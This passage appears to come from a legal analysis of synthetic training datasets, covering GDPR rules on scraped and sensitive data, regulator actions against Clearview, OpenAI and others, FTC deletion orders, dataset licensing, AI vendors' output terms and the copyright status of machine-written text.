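The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and some other matters unless a listed exemption applies. One exemption covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. It may cover the pilot's post, if he knew that anyone could read the forum, but it wouldn't cover a friend's reply mentioning his illness. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, processing the set is unlawful unless an exemption covers every sensitive item. Taken literally, that would prohibit almost any large scrape.

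The EDPB suggests that *GC and Others* (2019) may limit the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Four people had asked Google to remove links that appeared in searches for their names, including links to pages about religion and criminal proceedings. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google had to check a page only when someone asked it to remove the link, not in advance.

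A scraper can use this reasoning only if it meets four conditions. Its activity must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. The scraper must collect sensitive data only incidentally, despite taking measures to avoid it. Telling whether the data is there must be difficult or impossible. The scraper must also take measures to stop the data from spreading.

A company that scrapes a support group for people with muscle diseases can't argue that it collects health data by accident, because it intends to collect them. A company that scrapes a beekeeping forum has a stronger argument, but using a generator to rewrite the posts raises two problems. Unlike a search engine, which sends users to a page that somebody else published, a generator produces a new text. The company would also find it harder to plead ignorance of what the pages contain, because the generator processes every one of them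 and could flag any mention of illness.

Suppose the company scrapes ten million pages, one in 1,000 mentions somebody's health, and the generator catches 95% of these. The company can delete 9,500 pages but will miss 500. Those 500 seem to be the kind of leftover data the EDPB has in mind. A company that never ran the check would keep all 10,000 and could hardly argue that keeping them was unavoidable.

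The EDPB also expects developers to delete sensitive data as soon as they find it or receive a plausible request, to test the model's resistance to extraction, and to filter and monitor its output. A creator who publishes a dataset for others to train on can't filter or monitor the output of their models, and publication itself spreads any sensitive data in the dataset, so the creator has to remove that data before release.

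### Synthetic data as a remedy

In its draft, the EDPB recommends that developers consider using synthetic data instead of personal data before they scrape, and that after scraping they replace some or all of the real data with synthetic data where feasible. It also treats synthetic data as a possible less intrusive alternative in the necessity test. It does not discuss where the synthetic data would come from.

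The advice to consider synthetic data before scraping is circular for the Lyon company, because the company needs the forum posts to make its synthetic questions and answers. Its scraper still collects the pilot's post, and rewriting the post adds another processing step.

Replacing the posts afterwards can't undo the collection, but if the company deletes them and trains only on answers without personal details, the model has less about the pilot to memorise. The company loses most of this benefit if it also trains on the originals. The benefit also depends on what the rewriting leaves in. In the experiment by Amin and colleagues, Gemini removed nearly all identifying details but kept many opinions distinctive enough to trace.

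A developer can avoid collecting personal data by making synthetic data from sources that contain none, such as generating beekeeping questions from equipment manuals or inventing customer records from a template. Closed-book generation also requires no new scraping, although someone scraped pages to train the generator. The generator may have been trained on the pilot's post if he wrote it before that training, but no other company has to collect it, and closed-book generation does not use the post at all if he wrote it afterward.

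A developer can also collect less data by generating more examples from each page. To produce a million examples at one per post, the Lyon company needs a million posts. If it amplifies each passage a hundredfold, as in SYNTH, it needs 10,000. This affects far fewer people, but details about them may appear in a hundred versions, and models memorise repeated text much more readily. The EDPB lists deduplication among its safeguards, and amplification works against it. The company should therefore choose the 10,000 posts carefully and leave out the pilot's.

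The necessity test creates a different problem for developers who want to keep real pages, because a regulator could ask why they need them when synthetic text is available. The developers could answer that an alternative has to be equally effective, and cite Niklaus and colleagues, who found that models did better when trained on a mixture of rewritten and ordinary web text. This seems a good argument for using ordinary web text but a weak one for using text about identifiable people, because the writing in a thread about beekeeping equipment is as irregular as in one about somebody's diagnosis.

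It is also unclear how much replacing real data counts in a creator's favour in the balancing test. The replacement isn't an additional safeguard if data minimisation already requires it, but the EDPB's list of additional safeguards includes quickly deleting or anonymising unnecessary data.

### Reactions and the Digital Omnibus

Lawyers commented on the draft during the consultation, which ran from 8 July to 30 October. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a post on a law firm's blog, credits the EDPB with admitting that scrapers may not know what they have collected, that models cannot easily unlearn it, and that other authorities and courts are partly responsible for some of the necessary assessments. It argues that the requirements don't always reflect these admissions. Example 7 supports this criticism, since a privacy regulator applying it might have to decide whether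 a copyright opt-out was valid. The difficulty of unlearning matters less to a dataset creator, who can delete a record before anyone trains on it. The IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), from an association of privacy professionals, says major changes to the draft are unlikely.

Industry and privacy groups have also been arguing about the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. It would have added an Article 88c to the GDPR stating that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. CERRE, a think tank, welcomed this in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) because it would remove significant uncertainty. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, accepted that legitimate interest can be suitable if developers apply the three-step test correctly,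 but was wary of a special provision for AI.

The member states changed their minds about the article. In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) proposed dropping it, on the grounds that regulators already accepted legitimate interest for AI and that the GDPR should not single out one technology. A later version reduced it to an explanatory recital, which the law firm Noerr criticised as the wrong signal in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*. On 21 October, the member states agreed a negotiating position that restored the article as Article 88bis.

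Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the balancing test would remain and that people could still object. The privacy group noyb, however, argues in *AI* (2026) that processing in the context of AI would automatically be lawful, which its founder Max Schrems calls "digital expropriation". That seems too strong, because the legal ground named in the article includes the balancing test. noyb's criticism of the safeguards the member states added is stronger, because they mostly restate duties that apply anyway.

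Article 88bis would probably cover a creator who uses an AI model to rewrite pages but never trains one, because rewriting them involves operating the model. For sensitive data, Cornelißen reports a narrower exception that covers only what remains incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. A creator who publishes datasets would find it hard to keep the data away from third parties. Slaughter and May suggest that the EDPB's measures could indicate what safeguards the exception requires.

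None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, though Germany's main objections concerned other parts of the package. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted during the negotiations to keep requiring companies to justify any use of real data, which would have given developers another reason to consider synthetic data first. The two members leading the work in the European Parliament disagree about how far to loosen the GDPR, and in October they had more than 1,500 amendments to go through. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can't begin negotiating with the member states until it does.

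## How have regulators acted on scraped data, and do their orders reach what was made from it?

European regulators have imposed large fines for scraping, but the largest are apparently unpaid, and a court has annulled the best-known fine against a chatbot developer. None of the cases concerned a synthetic dataset, but in several the regulator had to decide what to do with something a company had made from the scraped data.

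### Clearview AI

Clearview, an American company, scraped photographs of faces from websites and social media. Its software converts each face into a string of numbers so police can upload a picture and search for matches.

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the first decision. The regulators found that Clearview had no legal ground for processing the photographs and no exemption for processing biometric data, and they ordered it to stop. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that the GDPR applies to it and has apparently paid nothing. It did not contest the Dutch fine in time to appeal. In *60 miliard tváří*, the Czech journalist Julie Vlačihová calls the case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and thinks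 the test is going badly.

The strings of numbers that Clearview computed from faces are derived data, and regulators readily treated them as personal data. In 2021, Hamburg's data protection authority moved to make Clearview delete the numbers computed from one complainant's face, but not the photographs. Each string exists to identify one person, while synthetic data only sometimes identifies anyone. A synthetic answer about the retired pilot's diagnosis can identify him, but an answer about hive care doesn't identify anybody.

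In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the ICO also ordered it to delete UK residents' data and stop adding more from public sources. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and later gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December.

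The Court of Appeal has to decide whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK, whether its processing "relates to" monitoring by its customers, and whether work for foreign governments is exempt (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The question about customers could matter to dataset creators. UK law covers a company with no British establishment only if it offers people in Britain goods or services, or if its processing relates to monitoring their behaviour. An American firm that scrapes the Harwich blog to write questions about bread for American users probably does neither. But if a customer's monitoring is enough, selling the dataset to someone who profiles the people in it might bring the firm within the law.

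Clearview also argues that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It presumably cannot tell from a face whether the person lives in Britain, so an order limited to one country's residents may be hard to obey without deleting far more. The maker of a synthetic dataset would have the same difficulty with pseudonymous forum posts.

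### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023, after a fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Most relevant to scraping, the Garante found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal ground for training its models before training began. The Garante also objected to OpenAI's privacy notices, its lack of age checks, its failure to report the data breach and its failure to run an earlier campaign.

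The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March without considering any of those findings. Under the GDPR, the lead authority for a company's cross-border processing is the regulator in the country where the company has its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. In February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary and became the lead authority.

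The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date. Judge Damiana Colla disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first regulator has already made a final decision. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that other European regulators investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Dublin.

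The web page for the decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), now carries only a notice that the authority has temporarily removed the text. There appear to be no reports of a further appeal. The Irish regulator can still examine the same conduct, so the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) goes a little far when it argues that this procedural defeat amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. But Italy's finding on the legal ground for training no longer has legal force, and no court has ruled on whether it was right.

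### Public posts on X, Facebook and Instagram

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for most large American platforms. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from training its Grok models on the public posts of European users. X agreed to suspend its use of posts from about three months that summer. The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced in September that X had made this commitment permanent and that the court had struck out the case. X paid no fine, and the court did not rule on whether the training was lawful.

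In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into that question, and it had apparently not reached a decision by early December 2026. Meanwhile, it has continued to obtain promises. In November 2026 X suspended training on information its Grok Bot agent had gathered about other people, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). On 4 December the Commission announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train on private messages.

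Undertakings like this are much quicker than fines, but they mostly cover a company's future conduct. X's undertaking also binds only X. If someone else had scraped the same posts and published rewritten versions, the undertaking would not affect that dataset.

Meta had more success in court. A German consumer organisation sought an injunction against Meta's plan to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts from 27 May 2025. The higher regional court in Cologne refused on 23 May. It held that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, and it saw no less intrusive method that would work as well. The judges gave weight to Meta's removal of direct identifiers and to users' ability to object or make their posts private.

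Public posts also reveal sensitive information about people who did not write them. The Cologne judges relied on the EU Court of Justice's search-engine ruling in *GC and Others* to conclude that the ban on processing these people's sensitive data takes effect only when they ask Meta to remove the data. The EDPB's later draft on scraping is stricter because it attaches four conditions to the same argument.

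The Cologne ruling was an interim decision with no further appeal, and other courts need not follow it. It also offers scrapers limited help, because two of the facts that helped Meta were that it could notify its users and offer them an objection form before it started training. The Lyon company has no account relationship with the beekeepers whose forum it scrapes, so it could not rely on either fact.

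### Canada's findings on OpenAI

Canada's federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published their conclusions in May 2026 in *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. OpenAI had scraped more than 99% of its pre-training data from publicly accessible sources. The commissioners accepted that building ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose but found the collection too broad, because it included forums and social media with little filtering.

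Canadian private-sector law relies on consent much more than the GDPR does. The Canadian exemption for "publicly available" information does not cover everything that is publicly accessible online. OpenAI argued that people had given implied consent. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners rejected this because much of the information was likely to be sensitive and few people at the time could have expected a company to train a model on it.

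The Canadian commissioners disagreed about whether OpenAI had since fixed the problems. It had retired both models and built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other details before training. The federal commissioner considered the complaint conditionally resolved, partly because the public now knows more about AI training. The British Columbia and Alberta commissioners found that OpenAI's models are based on scraped data for which it has not obtained and cannot obtain consent. Quebec's commissioner left consent and retention unresolved. The commissioners did not fine OpenAI, which disputed most of the findings but agreed to further measures and quarterly reports.

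The federal commissioner reasoned that retiring the old models ended the overbroad use of the data behind them. But many public datasets consist of text that people generated with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and none of OpenAI's commitments covers that text. Most of it isn't about a particular person, so privacy law doesn't apply to it. Privacy law can apply to a short biography of a living Canadian that GPT-4 wrote from memorised pages, but retiring models won't remove that biography from the datasets.

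### Does the illegality pass to a synthetic dataset?

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB considered what happens after a developer trains a model on personal data without a legal ground. It did not consider synthetic datasets, so everything below about the Lyon company is an analogy. The opinion also covers only the lack of a legal ground, not other breaches such as a failure to inform people.

Suppose the CNIL, the company's regulator in France, finds that the company had no legal basis for scraping the beekeeping forum. By then the company has turned the posts into questions and answers. Some repeat the pilot's diagnosis, but most are about hives.

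If a model retains personal data and its developer keeps using that data, the EDPB wants regulators to ask whether development and later use have separate purposes and how far the breach during development affects the later use. A developer that relies on legitimate interest for the later use must count that breach against itself in the balancing test. If a regulator orders the developer to delete the data, the later use must also stop.

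This is bad for the company when applied to the synthetic dataset. The answer about the pilot repeats what his post revealed, so an order to delete his data would be almost pointless if it covered only the post. The company could still say that most of its answers contain no personal data, and it can separate those from the rest much more easily than a developer can remove one person from a model. The EDPB would have regulators first order the erasure of the unlawful part of a training dataset, and consider erasing the whole dataset or the model only if that is impossible.

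**Another company takes the data over.** A company that deploys someone else's model has to check whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. The EDPB expects it to look at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach, and to check more thoroughly where the risk to people is greater.

A developer in Tallinn that downloads the Lyon company's answers would, by analogy, have to ask which sites they came from. After the CNIL publishes its finding, the developer could hardly claim ignorance. Before then, a brief check might be enough for answers about hive equipment but not for answers that mention illness. For the EDPB, it counts somewhat in a second company's favor if a model has built-in filters that the company cannot remove and that stop personal data from coming out. A dataset is worse than a model in this respect, because a text file has no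 such filters and the developer's staff can open it and read about the pilot.

**The company anonymises the data first.** The EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the use of a model if the model is truly anonymous and its use involves no personal data, so the earlier breach should not affect that use. Regulators can still act against the original collection and the anonymisation, and they should not accept a developer's claim that a model is anonymous without evidence.

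Makers of synthetic data will want to cite this part of the opinion. If the answers are anonymous, the Tallinn developer could use them even though the scraping was unlawful. This may reward a company for scraping first and cleaning up afterwards, but the company would still risk a fine, and withholding harmless answers about hives would do nothing for the pilot. The EDPB's approach seems reasonable if regulators actually check for anonymity. Rewritten forum posts that keep a distinctive story would often fail that check.

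National law may be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian rule that nobody may use data processed in violation of data protection law. An Italian regulator could argue that a synthetic answer containing the pilot's diagnosis is the same data reworded. That argument wouldn't extend to an answer that contains nothing about him.

### American orders to delete models and derived data

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices and enforces the federal law on children's online privacy. Since 2019 it has sometimes ordered companies to delete both wrongly obtained data and what they built with it.

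Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, developed facial recognition using some customers' photographs and images from public datasets. The FTC alleged that it had misled customers about the app's use of face recognition and about deleting their photographs when they closed their accounts. The 2021 order gave Everalbum 90 days to delete its "affected work product". WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 and paid $1.5 million because its Kurbo app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

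Two other orders use broader wording. In 2019 the FTC ruled against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. In January 2025 it finalised an order against Gravy Analytics, which sold people's location data without making sure they had consented.

| Order | What the company had to delete, besides the original data | Would it cover synthetic data? |
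|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | "any information or work product, including any algorithms or equations" that originated from the data | Yes |
| Everalbum, 2021 | "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" | Probably not |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Models or algorithms developed with the children's personal information | Probably not |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom" | Yes |
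| Gravy Analytics, 2025 | "any model, algorithm, or derived data" developed with past location data | Yes, though de-identification may save it |

If Everalbum had trained an image generator on its customers' photographs and used it to produce 100,000 faces of people who do not exist, it would have had to delete the generator, which is a model. The faces are neither a model nor an algorithm. The order also dealt separately with "face embeddings", the numerical codes Everalbum had derived from customers' photographs, which suggests that "models or algorithms" did not include derived data. Everalbum could therefore have argued for keeping the faces and training a new model on them, which would have defeated much of the order's purpose.

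It would have lost that argument under the Rite Aid wording, since synthetic faces are data derived from the photographs. The words "in part" also prevent a company from avoiding deletion by mixing in lawful sources. Read literally, they would cover a model trained on a billion records, even if only one was unlawful. Deleting a single row from a synthetic dataset is a much milder remedy, but it requires the creator to know which source produced that row.

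Gravy Analytics was allowed to keep past location data if people had consented or if it de-identified the data. A company in its position could try to keep synthetic journeys that match nobody's real movements.

These orders are a less direct threat to someone who rewrites public web pages. The companies had generally deceived their own customers, ignored the rules on children's data or handled sensitive information carelessly. A scraper has usually made no promise to the Harwich blogger, and federal law does not generally require a legal ground for collecting her post. The FTC could act more easily against a company that tells its users it will not train on their messages, then trains on synthetic conversations made from them. Most of the orders were also settlements, so no court had to decide how far the FTC's power to demand deletion goes.

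South Korea has used the same remedy. In January 2025 its privacy regulator found that the payment service Kakao Pay had sent about 40 million users' data to the Chinese company Alipay without proper consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored the risk that customers' payments would fail. The regulator fined Kakao Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

### When other people already have copies

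A deletion order binds the company that receives it. Suppose the Lyon company has published a million answers, the CNIL finds that 600 of them reveal somebody's health, and 400 people have already downloaded the file. The company can quickly replace its own file, but the GDPR also requires it to notify the recipients. The EDPB's opinion mentions this duty for developers who have passed a model to someone else. The FTC's order against Rite Aid similarly required the company to tell third parties to delete what they had received.

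To comply, the company must first identify the recipients. A hosting platform may have account names for some of them and only a download count for the rest. The company must then tell recipients which 600 answers to delete without drawing attention to the contents. Publishing a list of the answers would also republish the pilot's diagnosis. If the company uploads a corrected file instead, anyone who still has the old one can compare the two and find the answers that the CNIL considered sensitive. Row numbers or short codes computed from each answer would be safer, since recipients could delete the matching rows without the company printing their text. But neither method works well for recipients who have shuffled, translated or rewritten the dataset.

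LAION faced a similar problem with LAION-5B, its list of image links, though no regulator had ordered it to act. It withdrew the list in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse images. In August 2024 it released a version with 2,236 such links removed and encouraged people to use it to clean their old copies. Nobody could make them do so, and LAION could not tell how many did.

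The Tallinn developer is responsible for its own copy, and the Estonian regulator can order it to delete the answer about the pilot if the developer has no legal ground for keeping it. If the developer has already trained a model, the EDPB wants the regulator to consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data and the cost of the remedy. Destroying a large model because of 600 answers would probably be disproportionate unless someone could get the model to repeat them. A developer in Texas with no European customers can most likely ignore the message, much as Clearview has ignored its fines.

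## What licence can a synthetic dataset carry?

A dataset's download page usually names a licence, such as Apache 2.0 or CC BY 4.0. The licence covers only the rights of whoever grants it, though developers tend to read it as permission to use everything in the file. Suppose the Lyon company releases its questions and answers under CC BY 4.0, and some of the answers repeat a beekeeper's jokes. The company can't license the beekeeper's rights, so the beekeeper can still sue anyone who copies the jokes, including someone who downloaded the dataset and relied on its licence.

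To choose an accurate licence, the company has to know what the owners of its source documents allow, what the supplier of its generator allows, and whether the new text has any copyright of its own.

### Public licences on the source documents

Many websites publish text under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse it on stated conditions. The current licences all require users to credit the author, link to the licence and mention any changes. A non-commercial licence also forbids uses primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. Under a share-alike licence, anyone who publishes an adaptation must put it under the same licence or a compatible one. A no-derivatives licence allows private adaptations but not published ones, so a company could rewrite such a page for its own training but not release the rewrite.

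Version 4.0 of these licences defines an adaptation as material based on the work and modified in a way that needs the copyright owner's permission, so whether a rewrite counts depends on ordinary copyright law. A close paraphrase or translation of the bakery post would be an adaptation, but a bare list of its facts would not. The licence conditions also don't apply where the law allows the use without a licence, for example under fair use. In the EU, this helps a creator who copies pages more than one who publishes rewrites, because the mining exceptions don't permit publication.

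The creator of a synthetic dataset cannot remove a licence condition on the source material by giving the dataset away. Suppose a university rewrites recipes licensed only for non-commercial use and posts the results under CC BY, which allows commercial use. The university's own use may be non-commercial, but it has offered food companies a permission that the recipes' authors withheld.

Some owners ask for more than their licence requires. SuttaCentral, a website of early Buddhist texts, releases translations under CC0, which gives up the owner's rights as far as the law allows, but asks people not to use its content in datasets for generative AI. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a study of classical texts and their translations, treats this as a request without legal force and passes it on to anyone who reuses the study's data. That seems right even in the EU, because an opt-out reserves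 a right that the owner has already given up by choosing CC0.

### A Wikipedia article turned into questions and answers

Wikipedia's text is under CC BY-SA 4.0, an attribution and share-alike licence. Suppose its article on Harwich contained this invented sentence: "The town's bakers lived off the packet ships, whose captains wanted bread hard enough to survive the crossing and cheap enough not to be missed if it didn't." A generator might make these records from it:

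| Record | What it takes from the article | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| "Who were the main customers of Harwich's bakers? The packet ships." | A fact | Any |
| "What bread did the captains want? Hard enough to survive the crossing and cheap enough not to be missed if it didn't." | The writer's joke, so it is probably an adaptation | CC BY-SA, with credit |
| Either of these with the article's paragraph attached | A full copy of the paragraph | CC BY-SA for the paragraph, with credit |

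Giving credit is fairly easy, because Wikipedia accepts a link to the article. The creator can add a column of links to the dataset and a note that a model changed the text.

Share-alike doesn't automatically extend to the whole dataset. Putting an adapted record in the same file as 10,000 unrelated ones doesn't turn the others into adaptations, so the creator could license each record separately. But sorting millions of records by whether they keep somebody's expression is hard, so the safer course is to put everything made from Wikipedia under CC BY-SA. Stanford University chose that licence for SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages.

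Combining sources within one record can be worse. If an answer adapts both a Wikipedia article and a page under a non-commercial share-alike licence, each licence requires the creator to publish the answer under its own terms. The creator can't comply with both, so they have to drop the record or get permission from one of the owners.

### What the generator's supplier allows

A company that sells access to a generator normally gives customers any rights the company has in the output but restricts how they use it. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers to use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. It makes exceptions for classifiers and similar tools that the customer does not share, and for fine-tuning through OpenAI's services.

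Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit using Claude to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence" model. Its commercial terms forbid business customers from training competing models without its approval, according to an extract published by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. They also forbid supporting anyone else's attempt to do so, so a customer who publishes conversations written by Claude, knowing that others will train rival chatbots on them, could be in breach without training anything. Anthropic's terms for schools contain the same restrictions.

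Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* ban using the service to develop models that compete with it. ConductAtlas's *Gemini API Terms of Service* still listed that restriction in May 2026.

These clauses leave it unclear which models compete. A tool that recognises diseases in photographs of hives probably doesn't compete with ChatGPT, and a general assistant clearly does. The Lyon company's chatbot about hobbies falls between the two.

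OpenAI's agreement also requires customers to promise that they have all the rights they need to submit their prompts, and to cover OpenAI's costs if someone brings a claim over the content. A company that submits a million scraped forum posts for rewriting makes that promise about each post, and would have to rely on something like fair use or the EU's text and data mining exceptions for it to be true.

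Models that anyone can download often have less restrictive terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 and later versions lets people train other models on the output, but the name of any such model they release must begin with "Llama". Google's terms for earlier Gemma models treated a model trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma as a derivative, subject to the same use restrictions. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026, *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*).

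| Generator | Training a competing model on the output | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's services | Forbidden | Exceptions for private classifiers and OpenAI's own fine-tuning |
| Claude, under Anthropic's commercial terms | Forbidden | Anthropic can approve exceptions |
| Gemini, through Google's API | Forbidden | None stated in the clause |
| Llama 3.1 and later | Allowed | "Llama" must begin the new model's name |
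| Gemma before version 4 | Allowed | Google's use restrictions may carry over |
| Gemma 4 and Mistral NeMo | Allowed | Apache 2.0 puts no condition on output |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Allowed | DeepSeek expressly permits distillation |

### Does a ban on training follow the text?

Suppose one of OpenAI's customers publishes 50,000 ChatGPT replies, and the developer in Tallinn downloads them to train a rival chatbot. The customer has probably broken its agreement with OpenAI, but the developer never made one. If OpenAI owned copyright in the replies, the developer would need OpenAI's permission to copy them. However, OpenAI has assigned the customer whatever rights it had.

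The developer may be free to train even if it has its own OpenAI account. The agreement defines output as what the service produces from the account holder's own prompts, and excludes replies generated for other users. OpenAI would have a better case if the developer had asked the customer to produce the dataset, since many legal systems let a company sue someone who knowingly induces another to break a contract.

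OpenAI's remedies against the customer are also uncertain. The agreement generally caps damages at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but the cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, which OpenAI would surely allege against anyone who set out to copy its model. The ban on competing models is not on the list of clauses that survive termination, so a former customer could argue that it may train on replies it saved. OpenAI could answer that obligations that arose before termination continue.

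Anthropic's consumer terms differ in that the company assigns its rights in the output only if the customer complies with the terms. In theory, a customer who trains a rival model never receives those rights. Anthropic would then have a claim against later downloaders only if copyright protects the output.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that the restrictions in AI companies' terms of use have a weak legal basis, because the companies probably own no copyright in the output and copyright law may displace a contract that tries to create an equivalent right. The argument seems strongest for text that is already in circulation, and a supplier can still close a customer's account without owning copyright in the output.

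### The distillation disputes

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its models' output for training. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, alleging more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Rowe, 2026, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*). In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). No court appears to have ruled on any of these accusations.

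Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or merely learning if AI output has no copyright. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, criticises the US government for defending it as fair use when American companies train on the world's writing, but calling it an attack when Chinese companies train on the output of American models.

The charge of inconsistency is largely fair about the copying. If a developer may learn from a blogger's posts without permission, it has little basis for objecting in principle when someone learns from its chatbot, particularly if the blogger's terms also prohibited AI training. But Anthropic's allegation also includes opening accounts fraudulently, which a scraper reading an open blog doesn't do, so a company can consistently defend the scraping and object to the false accounts. The allegation has little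 bearing on a researcher who downloads a public dataset of Claude's replies.

### Does machine-written text have copyright?

OpenAI and Anthropic both assign their rights in output "if any", and in the United States there may be none. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said his "Creativity Machine" had made by itself, and claimed the copyright as the machine's owner. The Copyright Office refused, and Judge Beryl Howell upheld the refusal in 2023 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence*). She held that American copyright protects only human creations, so the picture had no copyright that could pass to Thaler. A federal appeals court affirmed the ruling in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

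Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no human was involved, so the case didn't settle how much human involvement would be enough. In January 2025, in the second part of its report on AI, the Office concluded that prompts alone, with the technology then available, don't give a person enough control over the expression. People can still own their own text where it remains visible in the output, their creative edits, and their creative selection or arrangement of the material. *Mind the Ownership Gap?*, by Kamocki, Bond and colleagues, describes an artist who used at least 624 prompts to make one picture and still could not register it. A dataset creator who applies one prompt to a million pages has a much weaker claim.

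The dataset's creator may own the copyright in the prompt, the answers an editor rewrote by hand, and perhaps the selection of records. Picking 2,000 examples for their humour is a creative selection, but using software to keep the highest-scoring tenth of a file probably isn't.

To be protected by copyright in the EU, a work must be its author's own intellectual creation. Kamocki and colleagues explain that this requires free and creative choices, not just skill and labour, and they doubt that autonomous AI output can qualify. Britain has protected computer-generated works since 1988, so a British creator may have more to license. However, they see little evidence from Britain that such a right solves the problems of generative AI.

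A copyright licence has little effect on text that has no copyright. If a company puts CC BY on machine-written paragraphs, people in the United States can still copy them without its permission and without giving it credit. The company might be able to bind people by contract if they accept its terms before downloading, but not people who get a copy elsewhere. Kamocki and colleagues also warn of "copyfraud", in which people claim copyright in AI text by signing it. Under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, courts presume that the person named on a work is its author until someone proves otherwise, but a creator who has called the dataset synthetic has already supplied much of that proof.

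If the output keeps someone else's expression, such as the blogger's comparison between Joan Pettifer and a dog, the dataset's creator can't license that part or release it under CC0.

### The EU database right

The EU's database right, which doesn't depend on a human author, may still protect a dataset without copyright. It belongs to a maker who invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents, and it lasts 15 years. But in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the Court of Justice held that money spent creating the data doesn't count towards that investment.

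That is a serious obstacle for synthetic data. What the Lyon company spends on running its generator, and on checks during generation, presumably counts as spending on creating the answers. Spending on checking the finished answers, or on organising them so that people can search them, might qualify. An American company generally can't claim the right, because it is available only to EU nationals, residents and companies.

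If the Lyon company does have the database right, the share-alike condition can apply to it. Under CC BY-SA 4.0, anyone who includes a substantial part of a protected database in a new one must license their own database right on the same terms. This requirement covers the collection as a whole, not the individual records, so it could matter even if each record takes only facts.

### How the makers of Agaram handled their licences

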